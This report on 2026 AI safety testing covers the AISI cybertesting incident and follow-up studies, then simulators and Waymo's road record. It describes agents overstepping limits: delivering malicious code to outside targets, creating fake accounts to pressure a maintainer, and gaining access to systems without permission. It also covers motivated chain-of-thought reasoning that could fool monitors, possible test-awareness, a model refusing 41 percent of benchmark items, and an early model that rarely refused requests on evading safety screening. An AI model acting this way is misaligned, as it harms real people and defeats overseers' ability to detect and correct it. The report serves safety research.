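The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with several models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters to measure their full abilities. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

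The test was supposed to measure skill. AISI discovered the misconduct because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Without that side effect, the misconduct might have gone unnoticed in the logs, as happened at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems without permission. The search had missed a set of records, and Anthropic found a fourth case only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator. That case dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for seven months. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

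Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common this behaviour is. Each challenge began with notes on earlier failed attempts and specified which target the model was allowed to attack. The researchers recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' chains of thought for the reasons they gave when they did not go through with it.

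| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (percent) | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Not allowed, or harmful |
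| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

*Adapted from Järviniemi and colleagues.*

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way, so its score may be due to a lack of skill. Järviniemi and colleagues think such obstacles may partly explain why attacks became more common as capability increased, from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The argument about priors predicts the opposite trend. Greater skill made the failures easier to see, because the weaker models could not carry them out. Better causal priors could have the same effect if they helped an agent get past unfamiliar obstacles.

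Opus 5.5's rate of zero is more encouraging, but it doesn't rule out rare attacks. If the rate comes from about 300 runs, as Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 percent suggests, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent by the rule of three.

A larger doubt is whether the newer models recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The later Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised it far more often. They may be better aligned or better at recognising tests, and the researchers can't tell which. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, concluded in 89 percent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it inferred that no real people were involved. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*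 (2026) confirms that they were more frequent than those of its two predecessors.

More realistic tests might reduce this doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated deployment with traffic from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

### Right answers and wrong actions

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident with simulated responses. They took the notes Mythos 5 had been working from, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, it usually answered after about four additions that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers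 also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even in situations where their answers to questions indicated that attacking would cause harm. An overseer who tested them only with questions would have recorded few failures. The gap resembles the one between infants, who look longer when a ball appears beyond a barrier, and toddlers, who open the wrong door when searching for it, though the cause may be quite different. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to check.

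Depending on the model, the chain of thought contained explicit reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks. Mythos 5 often argued instead that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue, which they call a form of "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning can mislead both human overseers who read it and automated monitors. In a separate incident, Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false justification made the conduct look acceptable.

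### Finding failures in simulated worlds

AISI ran its 100 challenges in Petri, a tool in which a language model simulates the responses of the computer systems that an agent tries to use. The agent can't harm anyone outside the simulation, and testers can create situations that would be expensive or dangerous to build for real. But the simulation has to be realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would with real systems.

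*GlobeBench* measures how well language models can simulate software environments. Each of its 1,632 items contains a history of actions and responses in an environment, followed by one more action. The model has to predict what the environment will return, and the researchers compare the prediction with what happened when they ran the action. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6 percent correct. On 631 of the items, no model gave a correct prediction.

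Across the 20 models, predictions were right 53 percent of the time when the correct outcome was an error or a refusal, but only 16 percent of the time when the action succeeded. The models predicted an error for only about 1 percent of the actions that worked, so a general expectation of failure doesn't explain the gap. Saban and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between the items, since nearly all the error items are short and leave the environment unchanged. Among items from generators that produce both errors and successes, the gap shrinks to 4.6 percentage points.

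Side effects are a more serious weakness. For example, deleting a library member's account might also release the books the member had reserved. The models were right 43.5 percent of the time when an action changed nothing, but 5.1 percent of the time when it also changed things not named in the action. Most of the items with side effects also have long histories, so the two difficulties are hard to separate.

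This matters for overseers because some failures they want to find are side effects. When the agent in Gray Swan's scenario deleted the shared file, it harmed another team. A simulator that didn't keep track of that team would have shown a successful clean-up. However, GlobeBench is stricter than most safety tests need to be, since a simulated company network has to be coherent but doesn't have to match a real one in every value. It also counts refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 percent of the items.

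Simulators of the physical world have a similar problem with details. The Gemini Robotics team checked its Veo simulator against real robots, and the results support using it to compare control systems and find examples of unsafe behaviour. But the checks didn't measure how many hazards the simulator fails to produce, and FlipTest found that video generators often miss the physical detail that decides an outcome.

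Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, that can generate road situations its cars rarely meet. A developer can use such a simulator to test driving software on a flood or a closed road many times without waiting for a real one. But someone still has to think of the situation, and the simulated road workers, cones and police cars have to behave enough like real ones to expose the software's mistakes.

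### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported this figure in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). It also reported that several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

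The safety figure and the ban are compatible. The closure incident happened after the analysis ended, and it would not have counted as an injury crash anyway, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. An average over 270 million miles is also weak evidence about a situation that occurs in very few of them. Any testing Waymo did before it opened freeway rides did not prevent its cars from driving into a closed section of road or from treating a police roadblock as something to drive around.

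The cars avoided hitting anything but didn't respond properly to what the closure and the patrol cars meant, so neither mistake looks like a failure of intuitive physics. A car could predict very accurately how objects move and still make both mistakes. Accurate predictions might even make the mistakes harder to find in testing, if testers looked mainly for collisions.

That November, Waymo also issued two safety recalls on the same day, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and one still had no fix by the end of the month. A recall can mean that a car is unsafe, but it also requires someone to find the fault and the manufacturer to acknowledge it. Counting recalls alone could make a well-monitored company look worse than one whose faults nobody has noticed.

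### Comparing unlike records

Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets in mid-November. At that rate, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about every two weeks. If AISI runs a model a few dozen times, it would almost certainly not see a failure that rare. One system may therefore have more known failures than another just because it has been used more.

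Reporting also differs, because police officers and other drivers can see a car enter a closed road, while a software agent's mistake may appear only in a log. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from sites that programmers use. A language model sorted them and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the uses that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They do show that users notice different things from testers. About 43 percent of the reports concern agents that did more than their users wanted, and only 6 percent concern reward hacking.

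Even a thorough test covers only the failures it measures. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a different weakness in an early version. That version rarely refused requests on a test about evading safety screening when the separate filters for biological misuse were switched off, although earlier OpenAI models had often refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout. The testers found the failure before release because they had switched off filters that would otherwise have hidden it.
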